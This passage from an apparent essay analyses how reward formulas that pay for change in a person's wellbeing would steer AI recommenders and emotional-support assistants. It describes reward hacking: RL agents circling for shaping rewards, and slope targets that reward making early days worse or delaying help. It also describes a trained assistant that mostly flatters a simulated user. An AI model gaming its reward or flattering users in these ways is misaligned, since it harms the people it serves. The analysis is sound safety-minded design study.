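Your friend has therefore benefited you only if good things count for more when they come later or if gains are good in themselves. Both views conflict with Dorsey's judgments about the weekends and the wine. Someone who accepts those judgments could still allow reordering to break ties, since it makes you no worse off when the total stays the same. It would be much harder to justify giving you worse films overall so that the month could end better.

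Other people can help bring about the kind of improvement Velleman values. A piano teacher can set pieces in a sensible order, but the pupil does the practising, and what they learn from the early pieces lets them play the later ones. A teacher could also raise a pupil's mood by setting a month of pointlessly difficult exercises followed by something easy, but the hard month would have contributed nothing to the pupil's success, just as the politician's struggles contributed nothing to winning the lottery.

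## What does an objective that pays for change tell a system to do?

Designers who want an AI system to value improvement need a formula for it, and quite different formulas fit the words "reward change". The table shows how the steady, rising and falling profiles score under five such formulas and, for comparison, under the level target.

| What the designer rewards | Steady: 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | Rising: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Falling: 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
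|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing (a level target) | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Every change from one day to the next | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Every change, with each day's counting a tenth less than the last | 0 | 3.1 | −3.1 |
| Rises only | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Slope | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the best day and the last day | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Four of the five formulas rank the rising profile first, but we can't infer much from this about how a system would behave. The three profiles begin at 7, 2 and 6, and a system can't choose how well off someone is when they first open the app. Training gives the system a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. To find out which policy scores highest under a formula, we have to compare the things a system could do for one person from the same starting point.

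### Adding up every change

Suppose a system's reward each day is the person's wellbeing that day minus their wellbeing the day before. Over five days, the rewards add up to:

(w_2 − w_1) + (w_3 − w_2) + (w_4 − w_3) + (w_5 − w_4) = w_5 − w_1

Each middle day appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. This is the last-minus-first target again, and it gives days two, three and four no weight. If someone starts at 2 and ends at 6, the system scores 4 whether the days in between were all 9s or all 0s. Day one is already over when the system starts work, so the best policy is the one that makes day five as good as possible, which makes the formula a level target for a single day.

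That is often what designers want when they train a system to complete a task. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to work through a series of images, save the facts they would need later and answer a question. At each step, a program measured how much of the task an agent had completed with valid evidence. Some agents received the change in this measure as their reward, and others received the measure itself at every step. The first group completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks and the second 22.6%. Agents with no reward for progress, only penalties for errors, completed 23.8%.

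Rewarding the level of progress means rewarding an agent again at every step for work it has already done. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent can then earn more reward by collecting all the evidence early and never answering than by working steadily and finishing. That is clearly the wrong result for a task, because the evidence is useless without an answer. But a person's good day is worth having even if it leads to nothing. An agent solving an image puzzle should earn no reward for keeping the progress it has already made, whereas keeping someone well is a large part of a wellbeing system's purpose.

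Adding up changes has the advantage of cancelling constant errors in a user's ratings. If a user always rates their mood one point too high, a five-day total is five points too high, but the sum of the changes is unaffected because it equals the last rating minus the first. This helps when a designer compares people who use the scale differently, but makes no difference when a system chooses between two plans for the same user, since the error adds five points to both totals.

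### Discounting the changes

Training procedures commonly discount later rewards. Suppose the change on day t has weight g^(t−1), where g is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.9, the change on day two counts 0.9 times as much as it would without discounting, and the change on day three counts 0.81 times as much.

The middle days no longer cancel completely. Wellbeing on day three raises that day's change, which has a weight of g², and lowers the next day's change, which has a weight of g³, so its net weight is g² − g³, or (1−g)g². In general, a middle day t has a weight of (1−g)g^(t−1). The first day has a weight of −g, and the last day, T, keeps its full weight of g^(T−1) because no later change subtracts it. With g at 0.9, the weights over five days are −0.9, 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.656, so the last day counts nine times as much as the day before it.

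The last day's extra weight depends on there being a last day. As the period gets longer, g^(T−1) shrinks towards zero, and a person's wellbeing can't grow to make up for it on a scale that stops at 10. If the process never ends, the score is:

Score = (1−g) × (g w_2 + g² w_3 + g³ w_4 + …) − g w_1

The sum in brackets is a discounted level target. The system can't affect w_1, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The two targets therefore rank all policies the same way.

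Suppose someone's wellbeing is at 4 on day one. A quick plan would raise it to 7 on day two and keep it there. A gradual plan would add one point a day until it reached 8 on day five, then keep it at 8.

| | Discounted changes: quick | Discounted changes: gradual | Discounted level: quick | Discounted level: gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 63 | 67 |
| g = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 7 | 5.9 |

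Both targets favour the gradual plan when g is 0.9 because it leads to a better permanent level. When g is 0.5, heavy discounting makes that level count for less, and both favour the quick plan. Neither result comes from valuing improvement itself, so a designer who agrees with Glasgow that gains are good in themselves would not get what they wanted from this formula.

### Rewarding rises and ignoring falls

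A system rewarded for progress but not penalised for setbacks can gain from repeated falls and recoveries in someone's wellbeing, even though leaving out the penalty may seem kinder or more encouraging. If the person's wellbeing goes 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, the system gets 2 points for each recovery, or 4 in total, the same as for the rising profile. It gets another 2 points every two days for as long as the pattern continues. A system that keeps someone at 7 gets nothing. It would get the most reward by swinging the person between 0 and 10 for as long as possible.

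*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes this happening while training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first attempts, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and could then turn back without being penalised.

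In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives a version with simple numbers. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. If it does this for long enough, it gains more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

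*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. An agent given extra reward for moving right or down became worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had found a way to collect more reward by moving in a loop. More training would not have helped, since the agent was getting better at maximizing the reward it was trained on.

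The remedy is to subtract as many points for a fall as the objective adds for the matching rise. If Klassen's designer also subtracted 3 points for each step back, going back and forth would lose 2 points each time. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of remedy. If a reward depends only on a person's level before and after each step, and every loop back to the starting level adds up to zero, then each level must have a value, and the reward for a step must be the new level's value minus the old one's. These values needn't match the original scale. A designer could reward a rise from 2 to 3 more than a rise from 6 to 7, provided that a fall from 3 to 2 subtracted as much as the rise had added.

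Developers of programming agents now use this rule. If an agent breaks working code to repair it, *SWE-MILE* (2026) penalizes the break before it rewards any repair. The progress measure in *Tev* (2026) likewise drops when an agent destroys work it has completed.

A designer could also weight falls more heavily than rises. If falls count double, the pattern 5, 3, 5, 3, 5 scores −4. But then every temporary dip lowers the score, even if the person recovers completely. A system might therefore avoid recommending painful physiotherapy unless the eventual improvement was large enough to outweigh the penalty.

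### Potential-based shaping

The rule that falls must be penalized as much as rises are rewarded comes from research on how to give a system hints without changing its goal. An agent learning to ride to a distant target will rarely reach it by accident, so at first it gets almost no useful feedback. Designers can add small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, but the bicycle example shows how easily an agent can end up pursuing those rewards instead of the target. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that failure motivated the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

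Their method starts by giving every situation a number, P, called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be higher the closer it is to the goal. At each step, the designer adds the following to the ordinary reward:

g × P(next situation) − P(current situation)

We can see why this is safe by adding up the extra rewards over a long run, with the usual discounting:

(g P_1 − P_0) + g (g P_2 − P_1) + g² (g P_3 − P_2) + … = −P_0

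Each step adds a potential that the next step takes away. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that only the potential of the starting situation is left. The shaping lowers every policy's score by this amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to be sure it won't.

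The same cancellation means that potential-based shaping can't supply a goal. Suppose P is a person's wellbeing, which starts at 4, and the system has no other reward. Every policy then scores −4 in the long run, including one that makes the person happy for decades and one that makes them miserable. Müller and Kudenko (2025) likewise note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when a task has a goal, the incentive to reach it has to come from the original reward. Shaping can provide a head start, though. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* proves that, for a common type of learning system, shaping has the same effect as starting with higher estimates of the value of high-potential situations.

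Discounted changes in wellbeing are equivalent to a level target, but shaping with wellbeing as the potential gives a system no goal. The two formulas differ only in one factor of g, the discount factor. A change target rewards P(next) − P(current), where P is wellbeing, and shaping rewards g × P(next) − P(current). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1−g) × P(next), which is a small reward for the level of wellbeing at the next step. If g is 0.9 and someone stays at 7, the change target gives 0 for the day and shaping gives −0.7, a difference of a tenth of 7. So a discounted change target consists of a shaping term, which has no effect on the best policy, plus a level target.

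Shaping can penalize an improvement from one day to the next. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rise from 7 to 7.5 gives a reward of 0.9 × 7.5 − 7 = −0.25, and Müller and Kudenko show that small improvements in any smoothly varying positive potential are penalized in the same way. The penalties don't change which policy is best, because they cancel over the whole run, but they can make that policy harder to learn.

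The cancellation also depends on how the run ends. If it stops after T steps, the last potential is never subtracted, which leaves a term of g^T × P_T. A system could then earn more reward by ending in a situation with high potential. The usual solution, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) attributes to Grześ, is to count the potential of the final situation as zero. Müller and Kudenko add that designers must do this even when a run ends only because time is up. If the maker of a wellbeing app trained its system in 30-day blocks and forgot this step, the hints would add a bonus for a good thirtieth day. Without discounting, a target that adds up every change equals this leftover term minus the starting value.

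A designer whose target is a person's wellbeing over several years could use weekly progress as a potential, so that the system gets feedback sooner. This would affect how quickly the system learned, but not what it was trying to achieve.

### Rewarding the slope

A fitted slope uses more of the profile than last-minus-first, so it may seem like a safer target. To calculate it for five days, subtract the average day number, 3, from each day's number. This gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Then divide by the sum of their squares, which is 10. The slope is the person's wellbeing on each day multiplied by the resulting weights:

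Slope = −0.2 w_1 − 0.1 w_2 + 0 w_3 + 0.1 w_4 + 0.2 w_5

The negative weights reward a system for making the early days worse. If the first day of the rising profile falls from 2 to 0, the total drops from 20 to 18, but the slope increases from 1 to 1.4. Fletcher's example of the parents who could give their child's life an upward slope by moving to a worse town illustrates the same problem.

If the first day is over before the system can act, a last-minus-first target doesn't reward it for making someone worse off, because only day one has a negative weight. A slope target still does, because day two also has a negative weight. The problem grows with the length of the period. Over a 30-day month, each of the first 15 days has a negative weight, so the policy that maximizes the slope is to make someone as badly off as possible for the first half of the month and as well off as possible for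 the second.

A slope can still be a good description of how someone has been doing, since one unusual day affects it less than it affects the difference between the first and last measurements. It becomes dangerous when it is used as a reward. Adding a small bonus for slope to a level target is less risky, because the bonus can be small enough that harming someone never increases the system's total reward.

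### Rewarding a good memory

A designer who wants people to rate an experience highly afterward might use the peak-end rule as a target and reward the average of a person's best day and last day. This target doesn't fit standard training methods, which assume that a score is the sum of the rewards at each step, because the score for the best day is a maximum over all the days.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) provides a general solution. The system keeps a running score, and its reward at each step is the change in that score. If the score is the average of the best day so far and the current day, the falling profile produces scores of 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4. The system earns 6 points on the first day and loses half a point on each later day, which leaves the correct final score of 4.

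The system also has to keep track of the person's best day so far to choose well. Suppose two days are left, and it can arrange either an 8 followed by a 3 or two 5s. If the person's best day so far was a 4, the first plan scores 5.5 and the second scores 5. If their best day was a 9, the first scores 6 and the second scores 7, because the 8 no longer adds anything. Two people who feel the same today can therefore need different plans. Nägele and colleagues show that methods that don't keep such a record can fail even in a problem with only two steps.

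The resulting policy would be to arrange one wonderful day and a good ending, even if the person spent every other day at 0.

The running-score method works for any objective, including total wellbeing. A running total of wellbeing grows each day by that day's wellbeing, so even a system that targets the level of wellbeing is rewarded for change in that total. To predict what a system rewarded for change will do, we need to know which quantity has to change.

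### Three ways to recover

To compare all five formulas on the same case, suppose a person's wellbeing starts at 2 and an assistant can help them raise it to 6 immediately, gradually or only after a delay.

| | Immediate: 2, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Gradual: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Delayed: 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 26 | 20 | 18 |
| Every change | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discounted changes (g = 0.9) | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
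| Rises only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slope | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Average of best and last day | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the immediate recovery, the person is at least as well off every day as with either of the others. Discounted changes rank the three recoveries in the same order as total wellbeing, and the discounted scores would stay the same if the person remained at 6 forever. Three of the formulas give the assistant no reason to help sooner. The slope reverses the order and rewards the assistant most for waiting until day four.

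An objective that rewards change can therefore be a level target in a different form, or it can reward a system for withholding help. This matters in practice because developers have already trained emotional-support assistants on changes in users' feelings. When a formula is a weighted sum of daily wellbeing, designers can check it by working out each day's weight. If any day after the system starts has a negative weight, the system can increase its reward by making that day worse.

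## How would recommender systems change if they valued improvement?

Recommenders mostly rank items by what a user will probably do next. On X, a model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the For You feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. X released this system's code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*.

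Some platforms also ask people what they think of the videos they watch. Facebook Reels asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A model learns to predict the ratings, and the feed promotes videos with high predicted ratings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2% in tests with more than 10 million users. The Chinese company Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking model on the answers. In a week-long test in two settings, satisfaction rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in each.

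Other platforms try to predict whether people will come back. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform. Asking how likely people were to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of next-day predictions from 78% to 83%, while asking whether the video had been worth their time did not improve accuracy. A platform that chose its questions by predictive accuracy would therefore drop the second question, even though it comes closest to asking whether the video did the user any good.

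*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) listed optimising for long-term outcomes as an open problem. Four years later, Denton and colleagues describe the problem as still open for wellbeing, because platforms mostly define long-term value as retention or continued engagement. There appears to be no published example of a deployed recommender that targets the trajectory of its users' wellbeing.

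Pinterest has come close to targeting change, though in activity rather than wellbeing. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied people who had used the site on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting rise to at least three days a week for the next two weeks. About 4% of these people made that jump. Wang and colleagues also compared each person's behaviour with their own recent baseline. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted a rise, while clicking on more images than usual for the number shown predicted the opposite. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for several kinds of deeper engagement. A designer who replaced active days with wellbeing scores could use the same method to look for behaviour that comes before people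 start to feel better.

### The order of a session

Suppose a feed has three videos that a user would enjoy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and that after each one the user has a 70% chance of staying for the next. Everyone sees the first video, 70% see the second and 49% see the third. The expected enjoyment is:

Best first: 3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.49 × 1 = 4.89

Best last: 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 3.87

Showing the videos from worst to best reduces expected enjoyment by about a fifth, because half the users leave before the best video. If the chance of staying were 95%, the reduction would be only about 3%.

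The table shows all six orders under three targets. The last two columns count only the videos that the user stays to see.

| Order | Expected enjoyment | Last video minus first | Average of best and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 4.89 | −1.19 | 2.41 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4.68 | −0.91 | 2.55 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4.59 | −0.28 | 2.21 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4.17 | 0.28 | 2.39 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4.08 | 0.91 | 2.16 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.87 | 1.19 | 2.19 |

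A last-minus-first target favours the rising order. Because the recommender chooses the first item here, the target also rewards it for opening with something worse than any of these videos. Using the user's mood on arrival as the baseline would remove that incentive, but the target would then depend only on how the session ended, and the recommender might learn to influence when people leave.

A designer could instead score each order by its expected enjoyment plus a small bonus for improvement. The best order stays 3, 2, 1 until the bonus reaches about a third of a point per point of rise. The steadily rising order is best only when the bonus is above three quarters of a point.

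Even a feed designed to leave people with fond memories of a session should usually open with its best video. If users judge a session by its peak and its end, and some leave early, the best order for three videos rated 1 to 3, with 3 the best, is 3, 1, 2. People who leave early have already seen the best video, and those who stay finish on the second best.

The example assumes that a dull video doesn't make people more likely to leave. In the model in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025), users leave as soon as they dislike something. Suppose such a user has a 90%, 70% and 50% chance of liking three videos. Showing them from safest to riskiest gives 1.85 expected likes, and the reverse order gives 1.17, more than a third fewer.

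The model also shows when a worse start can be worthwhile. In one example, half the users like one category 95% of the time and the other half like it 10% of the time, while everyone likes a second category about 80% of the time. Always recommending the second category yields about 4 likes per user. Always recommending the first yields 9.55, because the users who like it stay much longer, though the other half get almost nothing. A system that maximizes total likes would therefore choose the weaker start, even if its target gives no value to improvement.

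Designers of search engines face a similar choice when they score a session with several queries. Some measures give less weight to later results, since fewer people get that far. Others give them more weight, on the grounds that people judge a search by how it turned out.

### Concerts, tours and playlists

Operations researchers have studied order more closely for experiences that people usually sit through to the end. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, asked how to arrange activities so that customers remember them as favourably as possible. In their model, customers get used to the quality of what they receive, and their memory of each feeling fades. Das Gupta and colleagues found that short experiences should build steadily to a climax, while long ones should start fairly well, dip in the middle and climb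 steeply at the end.

A simple version of the model shows why length matters. Suppose people adapt halfway to the current quality each period, as in the earlier adaptation example, and each feeling loses half its weight in memory every period. The weights on the activities' quality, counting back from the last one, are then 1, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.19, −0.13 and −0.08.

If activities are numbered from worst to best, the best order for three is 1, 2, 3, and the best order for seven is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7. The worst of the seven come shortly before the two best because they make those feel better. The first activity hardly matters, because by the end people have mostly forgotten it and are no longer used to it.

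The negative weights mean that making an early activity worse can improve the memory of the whole. In a related model, in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, Li, Dai and Qi (2021) found that when the best activity is more memorable than the others, it can belong in the middle, with a low point just before or after it for contrast. They mention Michael Jackson's 1993 Super Bowl show, in which "Billie Jean" came second of five songs. When the designer can also choose the activities, the best selection may combine the highest and lowest in quality and leave out the middling ones, so a feed built on this principle might deliberately show people bad videos.

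Contrast also affects how much enjoyment is lost by using an improving order in the feed example. Suppose the user starts out used to 0 and adapts halfway after each video. The expected enjoyment of each of the six orders then lies between 2.87 and 3.02, so the advantage of starting with the best almost disappears. But the evidence for contrast is mixed. The experiments with jellybeans and songs found none. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* finds it in data on films, books, tourist attractions and restaurant meals. It also finds an opposite effect, in which enjoying one experience makes people enjoy the next one more. Because of this second effect, the ideal place for the best item can be the start or the middle.

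The same study finds that tour operators could gain a lot by offering different fixed sequences to different types of customer, but little by changing a tour as it goes along. It also suggests that saving the best activity can be useful when others might go wrong. A music app could similarly save a reliable favourite and play it after the listener skips two songs.

Playlists meant to change a listener's mood offer a better reason for gradual improvement. Music therapists sometimes start with music that matches how a person feels, then move step by step towards the mood they want. This is called the iso principle. Someone whose mood is at 2 and who wants to reach 6 might find a cheerful song irritating at first but enjoy it after several calmer ones. If the listener does respond this way, a recommender targeting the level of mood over the whole evening would choose the gradual playlist too.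 The sad songs at the beginning help because they prepare the listener to enjoy the later ones, and a listener who asked for such a playlist is less likely to leave during them.

### Variety across weeks

People can tire of things they like over several weeks. This is called satiation, and unlike adaptation, it comes from repeating the same kind of item and wears off after a break. *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services* adds satiation to a model with adaptation and fading memory and finds that the best sequence generally neither rises nor falls from start to finish.

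Suppose someone gets 6 points of enjoyment from cooking videos when they haven't seen any lately, but 2 points less for each week in a row that the feed has already shown cooking. They always get 4 points from travel videos, and a week of travel videos restores their enjoyment of cooking videos to 6.

| Four-week plan | Weekly enjoyment | Total | Last week minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking every week | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 12 | −6 |
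| Alternate, starting with cooking | 6, 4, 6, 4 | 20 | −2 |
| Travel, then cooking in the last week | 4, 4, 4, 6 | 18 | +2 |

A recommender that targets the level of wellbeing alternates between two kinds of video so that the user doesn't tire of either, and it needs no bonus for improvement to do this. A recommender that targets the difference between wellbeing at the end of the month and at the start withholds the user's favourite videos until the end.

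Some recommenders already reward novelty. Pinterest doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with an item unlike any of their existing interests. Wang and colleagues report that the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%, and saves from the home feed by 0.42%. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) describes a video platform that added predicted curiosity to its ranking score after an experiment with 516,201 people. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. Both systems encourage people to look at different things, but neither result shows whether anyone became better off.

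New interests can be good for people, especially if personal growth is part of wellbeing, but a familiar pleasure can be just as valuable. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that combined the chance that someone would try a show or playlist with a forecast of how strong a listening habit they would form. If someone enjoys the same podcast equally every Friday for a year, a target that adds up changes in wellbeing credits the recommender only for the first Friday, even though the person benefits on all 52.

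Whether a system should recommend a favourite or something new can also depend on its time horizon. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites research in which the right balance between repetition and exploration depended on whether the system favoured short-term engagement or long-term satisfaction. A designer who wants more exploration may therefore need to give the system a longer horizon rather than a reward for change.

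### Measuring wellbeing across months

A recommender that targeted wellbeing over months would need repeated surveys of the same people about their lives. Ratings of individual videos can't replace these surveys, because someone can get better recommendations every week while becoming lonelier.

Current surveys collect far too few answers to show any one person's trend. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watched 100 videos a day would answer at most about once every 100 days.

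Even monthly surveys would measure change poorly. Suppose a person's answers on a scale from 0 to 10 vary randomly around their true trend, with a standard deviation of 1 point. After six monthly surveys, the standard error is about 0.4 points for the average answer, but about 1.2 points for the fitted rise from the first month to the last. If the person were improving by 0.1 points a month, it would take about 17 surveys for the slope to be twice its standard error. Fewer answer options could hide the trend altogether. Meta reduces its five-point ratings to two categories for training, which is reasonable for sorting videos but would hide many small improvements.

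People who don't answer surveys can create a trend where none exists. If three users rate their wellbeing at 3, 6 and 9, the average is 6. If the unhappiest one stops responding, the average rises to 7.5. Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for non-response by giving more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, defined by traits such as age, region and activity. This works if the people who respond in each group resemble those who don't. It can't fully correct the average if people stop answering because they feel worse.

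Researchers also know little about how long to wait before measuring a change's effect. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news service built for research, which has to survey its volunteers before, during and after each study. Its developers knew of little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people's experience, or how long the effect lasts. In *Positive AI* (2024), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues note that wellbeing changes slowly while developers optimise AI systems quickly. A platform that updated its feed every week would change it about 26 times during a six-month survey.

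Early results can also be misleading. When Pinterest first penalised images that people opened and left within a second, its overall home-feed figures improved. Longer measurement then showed that less active users were engaging less and coming back less often. Pinterest fixed the problem with a half-second limit for those users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found evidence that a temporary campaign to support digital wellbeing raised engagement after it ended, the opposite of its aim. The campaign had changed what people saw, and the recommender learned from their responses to recommend content that matched them better.

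A recommender could get around the delay by rewarding behaviour that predicts later improvement, as Pinterest did with behaviour that predicts retention. But people often change their behaviour because their lives are already improving. Someone recovering from an illness may start saving recipes, but a feed that encouraged other patients to save recipes wouldn't speed up their recovery.

To find out whether a new feed improves wellbeing, a platform could randomly assign thousands of people to the old or new version and survey them for six months. Averaging over large groups removes most of the noise that makes individual slopes unreliable. Random assignment means both groups start with about the same wellbeing, so the group that ends up higher has improved more. The difference in their average wellbeing over the six months estimates the counterfactual gain, and the platform can measure it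 without rewarding the recommender for anyone's slope.

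## How have assistants been trained on changes in a user's emotional state?

Researchers have trained several chat assistants on how a user's emotional state changes during a conversation. Most of these assistants learn by talking to a simulated user, which is a language model playing a person with a problem. A judge model scores how that person is doing after each reply, so the developers get their data without asking anyone how they feel.

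### Rewarding a fall in unmet need

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example, a method for training assistants to hold emotional-support conversations. Each training conversation starts from one of 727 invented situations, many about careers or relationships. The character in each situation needs someone to understand what they are going through, soothe their feelings, and help them feel able to act. A separate number records how far each of these three needs is from being met, with zero meaning that it is fully met.

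After each reply, the judge rates how much the reply has done for each need and updates the numbers. The researchers treat the three numbers as a point in space and measure its straight-line distance from zero. The reward for a reply is the decrease in that distance.

Suppose a character starts at −4, −4 and −7. The distance is √(16 + 16 + 49) = 9. If the judge scores the next reply 1, 2 and 1, the character moves to −3, −2 and −6, and the distance becomes √(9 + 4 + 36) = 7, so the reply earns 2 points. A reply that increased the distance would lose points, so the rewards for a whole conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final one. The assistant can't earn more than 9 points from this character, however long they talk.

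The assistant has four conversations about each situation and learns from two equally weighted comparisons. The first compares the reward for each reply with the average reward for all replies in the four conversations. The second adds up the rewards from that reply to the end of the conversation, giving each turn 5% less weight than the one before, and compares this total with the totals from the same turn in the other conversations. The second comparison credits a reply for effects that appear several turns later.

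### Change against level

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested rewarding the character's level, so that a reply gets a higher reward when less distance remains after it. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with each reward and scored the results on EMPA, a benchmark in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays 30 characters and judges the conversations.

| How training compares replies | EMPA score, reward for change | EMPA score, reward for level |
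|---|---|---|
| With all replies in the four conversations | 38.5 | 18.2 |
| Only with replies at the same turn | 34.0 | 31.5 |

The untrained model scored 13.3, and the full method, which uses both comparisons and rewards change, scored 41.5.

An example shows why the level reward did so badly in the first row. Suppose a character starts at a distance of 9, and three replies change the distance to 6, then 4, then 5. The first reply helped most, and the third did harm.

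| Reply | Distance afterwards | Level reward | Compared with average | Change reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −6 | −1 | 3 | +1.7 |
| Second | 4 | −4 | +1 | 2 | +0.7 |
| Third | 5 | −5 | 0 | −1 | −2.3 |

The level reward gives later replies credit for progress that earlier ones made, so training with it discourages the most helpful reply but not the harmful one. Comparing third replies only with other third replies removes much of this bias and brings the level reward within 2.5 points of the change reward.

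Rewarding change therefore helps by identifying which replies deserve credit. This advantage doesn't show whether change matters more than level for the person. EMPA scores both versions on how well they meet the characters' needs, and the change reward was a better way to teach an assistant to meet them. Another comparison supports this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common method that gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, and based that credit on the total fall in distance. This also rewards change, but the resulting model scored only 33.7.

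The researchers say potential-based shaping inspired their reward, but the changes are the only reward here, so they define the goal. For a character with a fixed starting point, that goal is to end as close to zero as possible, preferably soon.

### Longer conversations

Giving more weight to the long-term comparison made conversations longer. When the researchers trained a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with weights from 0 to 1, the average EMPA conversation grew from about 26.9 to 32.3 turns. They consider this desirable because emotional support often takes sustained conversation, and an assistant that looks only one turn ahead may end it too early.

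The extra turns did not clearly help the characters. The model passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 cases when the long-term comparison had no weight, 9.0 when it had half the weight and 8.4 when it had all of it, though results became more consistent across trials. Some of the added length may be a good sign, since EMPA stops a conversation early if the character gets worse for five turns in a row. But successful conversations also became longer, so the assistant was typically taking more turns to meet a character's needs. That would be a drawback for a person with other things to do, and the benchmark's score does not appear to account for it.

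### A user who arrives happy

The researchers publish one conversation in full, with the judge's scores. The character begins by sharing "the most amazing news" that they have finally learned to parallel park. The assistant congratulates them, and the judge awards 1 point for each of the three needs. Over the next eight turns, the character remembers a harsh driving instructor, painful falls from a bicycle and a music teacher who suggested miming in the choir. The judge awards the same three points each time. The score changes only at turn ten, when the character calls their driving licence a certificate of shame, the assistant calls it a medal, and the judge awards 1, 3 and 3 points. By the end of turn twelve, the judge has awarded a total of 40 points for improvement, although the character was already delighted at the start.

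A happy person can still want someone to listen, so the need for empathy may fall while mood stays high. The score measures that need, and a designer would be wrong to read it as a gain in wellbeing. It is also hard to believe that nine replies, from a quick "awesome" to a reflection on making peace with one's past, all helped equally in all three ways.

The character keeps bringing up old humiliations partly because the researchers wrote situations that move from recollection to reflection, self-examination and emotional escalation. Someone with actual good news might have been satisfied after two replies. The assistant mostly praises the character and finds a flattering meaning in each memory. It offers no advice and asks no question that needs an answer. In the last turn, the character decides that a promotion and a car are within reach after all, and the assistant agrees completely. The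 judge awards its usual three points, though the character and the assistant haven't discussed how the character might get promoted.

### Final feelings minus initial feelings

*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure of change as one part of a larger reward. A judge estimates the user's emotional state at the beginning and end of a conversation, and the difference counts toward the assistant's reward. The assistant also gains points for factual reliability, sound reasoning about the user's situation and plausible predictions of how the user will react, and loses points for needless deliberation. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini simulates the users and judges the replies.

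A reward for final minus initial feelings trains the assistant the same way as a reward for final feelings alone, as long as the judge assigns the same starting value each time. This is because the training method compares conversations that begin from the same situation. Suppose three of them start at 2 on a five-point scale and end at 3, 4 and 5. The gains are 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so the conversations score −1, 0 and +1 relative to the average. The final levels have an average of 4 and give the same scores.

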